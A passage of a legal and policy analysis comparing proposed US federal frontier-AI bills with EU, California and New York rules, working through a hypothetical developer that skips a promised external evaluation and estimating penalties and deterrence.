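The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It copies the framework duty in California's SB 53 but adds much of the supervision that SB 53 lacks.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and could require a minimum period of outside testing, which no state official can clearly do now. Each large developer would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other. Like the audit that New York's lawmakers dropped, this one would probably uncover a shortened test, though perhaps months after the release.

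The bill covers companies mainly based on their spending. It defines a "large" developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. A company with $100 million in annual revenue could therefore need a framework under the bill but not under the state laws.

"Very large" developers, those that spend at least $10 billion and take in more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would face a further check. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, they would have to retain a federally licensed evaluator with access to unredacted records at any time. The evaluator would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That comparison is difficult because competent evaluators could agree on every test result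 and still disagree about how much economic benefit justifies a small chance of thousands of deaths.

An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable with a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

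The bill defines critical safety incidents more broadly than California law does, because it includes any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted as one.

In return, states would lose the power to impose their own requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, although its phrase "new substantive obligations" could be read as sparing existing laws. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The summary of the July bill mentions no time limit.

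States would keep some enforcement powers. A state attorney general who opted in would receive the audit reports and could seek the federal penalties. General laws would also stay in force, so California could probably continue its public nuisance case against OpenAI. But developers would have at least a year after the bill became law to publish their federal frameworks, and if the state duties ended immediately, nobody could enforce a framework in the meantime.

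### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would also override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but the federal supervisor would be weaker than under the FRONTIER Act.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model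 safe. If evaluators came to accept three days as a normal testing period, only Congress could require longer testing.

To block a model under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. A company that fears politically motivated orders has a reason to want this protection, and Hashim notes that the executive branch had targeted Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act also lets companies go to court, but the restriction could apply while the company contested it. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until Commerce won.

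The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode said this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. Hashim, however, considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

In June, Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

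### Proposals in the Senate

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

Warner had introduced a different bill in July, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). It would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The government could run its own tests and would depend less on whether the company had kept its promise to outside testers. Senator Josh Hawley's older bill would assign testing to the Department of Energy, according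 to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

All these bills use daily penalties, which put more pressure on a company to correct a violation than California's maximum of $1 million per violation does.

| Bill | Daily penalty | One violation lasting 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order | Up to $30 million; up to $300 million |
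| Schatz and Warner | Up to $250,000 | Up to $7.5 million |
| Warner, July | At least $100,000 | At least $3 million |
| Hawley | At least $1 million | At least $30 million |

When a developer shortens a test, it may be hard to say how long the violation lasts. A regulator could count every day until the developer completes the missing testing, while the developer would probably argue that the violation happened once, on the day of release.

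In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another approach, a bill that would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wanted to let the government block unsafe releases and to give developers a "duty of care", which would require them to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary request proof that companies were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under a duty of care, a developer could break the law while following its own framework if the framework's commitments were too weak.

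### Status after the November elections

Congress had apparently passed none of these bills by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

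### One national supervisor or continued state enforcement

The executive order calls for one national standard, "not 50 discordant State ones". Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that he wants "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards, instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

The patchwork of state laws on frontier safety is still small. AEI counts three states with such laws, and California's and New York's are nearly identical. The order's concern for start-ups is also a weak argument here, because both states exempt smaller companies from the framework duty. A better argument for a national supervisor is that few people can test frontier models, and one federal office could make better use of those people than several state offices competing to hire them.

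Supporters of state enforcement want federal rules to set a minimum. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September that "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI, 2026). Some conservatives also object to overriding the states. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

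The official who supervises developers under the FRONTIER Act would work for an administration that wants "minimally burdensome" rules, and might bring few cases. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standard too would reduce the risk of weak enforcement. It would also give California and New York audit reports and daily penalties, which they lack today. But the two states could no longer add stronger duties of their own, such as the licensed examiners in New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0.

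## One broken commitment under EU, California and New York law

Suppose a developer in California has $20 billion in annual revenue and has signed the EU Code. In its safety framework, it promises an independent external evaluation before every major release. On 1 February 2027, it releases its most capable model yet in the EU and the United States, including New York. The outside evaluators needed four more weeks, but a rival was about to launch, so management skipped the evaluation. The company's system card, published the same day, includes the sentence "We followed our safety framework."

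| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the authority learns of it | From the Model Report, by 1 February or up to 15 business days later | From the public transparency report on 1 February, or later from an employee | Same as California |
| What it can demand next | Records, then access to the model if the records are not enough | Records, if the Attorney General issues a subpoena | DIGIT can only ask; the Attorney General can issue a subpoena |
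| What it can order | Restriction or withdrawal of the model; stronger safeguards, apparently only after an evaluation | Nothing under SB 53; a court can order changes under older laws | Nothing under the RAISE Act; a court might not act on a single violation |
| What it has to prove | An intentional or negligent breach of Article 55 | The broken promise, or a materially false statement | Same as California |
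| Maximum penalty | $600 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

### How each authority would find out

A skipped evaluation is easier to discover than a shortened one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a signatory that used no external evaluator to explain in its Model Report which of two exceptions it relied on. If the AI Office let the company send an interim report first, this explanation could wait until 22 February.

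Signatories must also review their adherence as soon as they have reasonable grounds to believe they have materially departed from their framework, without waiting for the yearly review. That review would be a good first document for the Commission to request.

The company might falsely claim in its Model Report that an evaluation took place. The fines for misleading information probably don't cover such a report, so an official who doubts the claim should ask about the evaluation in an information request.

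Both states require the company's transparency report to cover the involvement of outside evaluators. To report truthfully, the company would have to state that none were involved. A journalist could compare that statement with the framework on the day of release.

The company could instead write that "external experts contribute to our safety work", which might be true of its earlier models. The Attorneys General would then probably depend on a tip from an employee or one of the evaluators.

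### The same facts, different breaches

The Commission would have the harder case, because the broken commitment is only evidence of a breach of Article 55. The company would probably begin its defense by invoking the Code's exceptions.

The company's most capable model yet could hardly count as no riskier than a reference model. To count, it would have to score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor increases that add no material risk. The company also could not claim that it had failed to find qualified evaluators, because they were available but needed four more weeks.

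The company has therefore departed from the Code, but the Commission would still have to show that the company's own tests did not meet the Act's requirements. Proving intent or negligence should be easier, because managers knew about the promise and chose the launch date anyway.

An Attorney General would need to prove only that the company promised an external evaluation and released the model without one. The Code's exceptions would not help the company unless it had written them into its framework. A company that had searched for months without finding a qualified evaluator could therefore comply with the EU Code and still face a penalty in California and New York. A company that had never promised an external evaluation could skip one in either state without breaking its framework, but would have to justify the decision to the EU's AI Office.

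The sentence in the system card is a separate violation only under the state laws. The company might argue that it honestly did not consider this a "major" release. That view would hardly be reasonable for its most capable model, but it could be a good defence for a modest update.

### The maximum penalties

For this company, the EU maximum of 3% of revenue is $600 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005%. New York's is the same for a first violation and $3 million, or 0.015%, for each later one.

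The state totals depend on how many violations a court counts. For *n* violations, the maximum is *n* × $1 million in California. In New York, it is $1 million + (*n* − 1) × $3 million, if the $3 million maximum applies to every violation after the first.

| What the court counts | Violations | California | New York | Both states, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skipped evaluation | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.01% |
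| The false statement as well | 2 | $2 million | $4 million | 0.03% |
| A transparency report that omits the evaluators as well | 3 | $3 million | $7 million | 0.05% |
| A skipped evaluation and a false statement in each of four releases | 8 | $8 million | $22 million | 0.15% |

If "subsequent" in New York's law means after a court has already penalised the company, New York's totals in a first lawsuit would match California's. Even on the stricter reading, a company would have to commit 201 violations in New York, or 600 in California, for its penalties to reach the EU maximum.

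Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). If the EU cap is based on revenue in the year before the decision, as it is in EU competition law, Anthropic could be fined at most about $138 million in 2026.

Anthropic's revenue then rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Those six months alone would put the cap for a fine in 2027 at $489 million. The cap depends on turnover, so the $80.7 billion net loss in the same filing, reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), would not reduce it. At its first-half revenue rate, Anthropic took in the equivalent of California's maximum fine for one violation about every 16 minutes.

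### Does the maximum fine predict deterrence?

Comparing the gain from a breach with the likely penalty follows the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of deterrence. If the new model raises this developer's revenue by 5%, or $1 billion a year, releasing it four weeks early brings in about $77 million.

| Penalty | Amount | Chance of paying at which the company breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| EU maximum | $600 million | 13% |
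| A quarter of the EU maximum | $150 million | 51% |
| A tenth of the EU maximum | $60 million | None; the company still gains if it always pays |
| Two violations in each state | $6 million | None; the company still gains if it always pays |

The state penalties could not deter this release by themselves, even if both Attorneys General won every case. That conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumptions. If only half of the $77 million were profit, a $60 million EU fine would deter the company once the chance of paying it reached 64%, but $6 million in state penalties would still be far too little.

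The EU maximum looks large enough to deter, but fines must be proportionate, so the Commission would rarely have reason to impose it for a single skipped evaluation. The European Commission's text of Article 101 also requires fines to be "dissuasive", which is an argument against a fine smaller than the company's gain from skipping the evaluation.

Delay makes even the maximum fine a weaker deterrent. If the company paid $600 million four years after release, and discounted future money at 10% a year, the fine would be worth about $410 million on the day of release. The break-even chance would rise from 13% to 19%. The managers who chose the launch date might also have left by the time of the fine. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, however, a later decision could also mean a much higher cap.

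The penalties for lying matter too, because a company that has skipped an evaluation must decide whether to admit it. In California, a false statement adds at most $1 million to the penalty for the broken commitment. That gives the company little reason to be honest if lying makes an investigation even slightly less likely. Lying to the European Commission is riskier because the fine for a misleading answer can be much larger.

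### Reputation and orders to withdraw a model

A company can lose more from damage to its reputation than from a fine. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied share prices after British authorities announced penalties for breaking financial rules, in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. They found that reputational losses were nearly nine times the size of the fines, and that these losses were associated with misconduct that harmed customers or investors but not with misconduct that harmed third parties.

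The distinction is useful here, although financial companies differ from AI developers. If the skipped evaluation would have found a weakness in the model's biological-weapons safeguards, the danger falls mainly on people who have no dealings with the company, so investors might not care much. The false statement, however, misled customers and investors directly, and a hospital or bank that relied on the company's safety claims might take its business elsewhere.

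A state lawsuit could therefore do more damage than its $1 million penalty alone, because the Attorney General would file a public complaint accusing the company of lying. A Commission decision might do less damage, since it need not be public. Either would do less damage if the company's main competitors had also weakened their promises.

An order to restrict the model works differently, because it can take away what the company gained. If the Commission kept the model off the EU market until the evaluators had finished, the company would lose the time it had tried to save there, but it could keep selling elsewhere. If a fifth of the extra revenue came from the EU, the restriction would cost the company about $3.8 million a week and take 20 weeks to cancel out the $77 million gain. It would cost much more if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

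A restriction needs to come quickly, because in the first month it could make the early launch pointless, but after a year the company might have replaced the model anyway. A likely restriction within weeks would probably deter this company more than a remote chance of paying $600 million. By early December 2026, companies had no public example to help them judge how likely or how quick such an order would be.

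The Attorneys General would first have to persuade a court, so a fast restriction is most realistic in the EU. The Commission could try to order interim measures if the missing evaluation pointed to a risk of serious damage, though its power to do so is disputed.

### If the company uses the model only internally

Now suppose the company never releases the model and uses it only to write software and help design its next model. On a literal reading, it has kept its promise, because it promised an external evaluation before a major *release*. Its statement that it followed its framework is then also true.

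The company would break its framework only if it had also promised an external evaluation before extensive internal use. California and New York require frameworks to cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, but developers can describe a purely internal review. If this company did promise an external evaluation and skipped it, the following duties would still apply.

| Duty | EU | California | New York |
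|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the framework | A voluntary commitment under the Code; the Act's coverage is disputed | Yes | Yes, if the company develops or operates the model partly in New York |
| Report on the model at release | No release, so no report | No release, so no report | No release, so no report |
| Send summaries of assessments of internal risk | No equivalent | Yes, to OES | Yes, to DIGIT |
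| Report serious incidents | A voluntary commitment under the Code; the Act's coverage is disputed | Yes, under a narrow definition | Yes, under a narrow definition |
| Avoid false statements about the framework | No general ban in the Act | Yes | Yes |

The EU becomes the weakest of the three jurisdictions. Signatories commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, but lighter tests can be enough during development. The full assessment, including external evaluation, is due before a model reaches the market.

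It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers internal use at all (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). One of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation, excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

Pistillo's best argument for coverage is that, under the same recital, a company's model counts as placed on the market if the company builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Internal models usually need such a system, with access to tools and company data, before they can do useful work.

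This argument is stronger for a model that writes the code for the company's chatbot than for one that summarises staff meetings, because the chatbot is a service to others. But putting a system into service means supplying it for use in the EU, and the Commission would struggle to establish this if only staff in California use the model. The Act's research exemptions could also apply.

New York's law also has a territorial limit. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that SB 53, by contrast, is not expressly restricted to developers based in California. If the developer kept all work on the model out of New York, DIGIT could not ask for its risk summaries, and California would be the only one of the three with a clear duty to enforce.

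California's Attorney General might still never hear about the skipped evaluation. No public document would mention it, and OES receives only summaries of assessments that took place. A safety employee, whom SB 53 protects, would be the most likely source.

Developers can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. If the developer in this example later decided to sell its model, it could commission the external evaluation then and have it ready by launch, but its staff would already have used the model for months without one.
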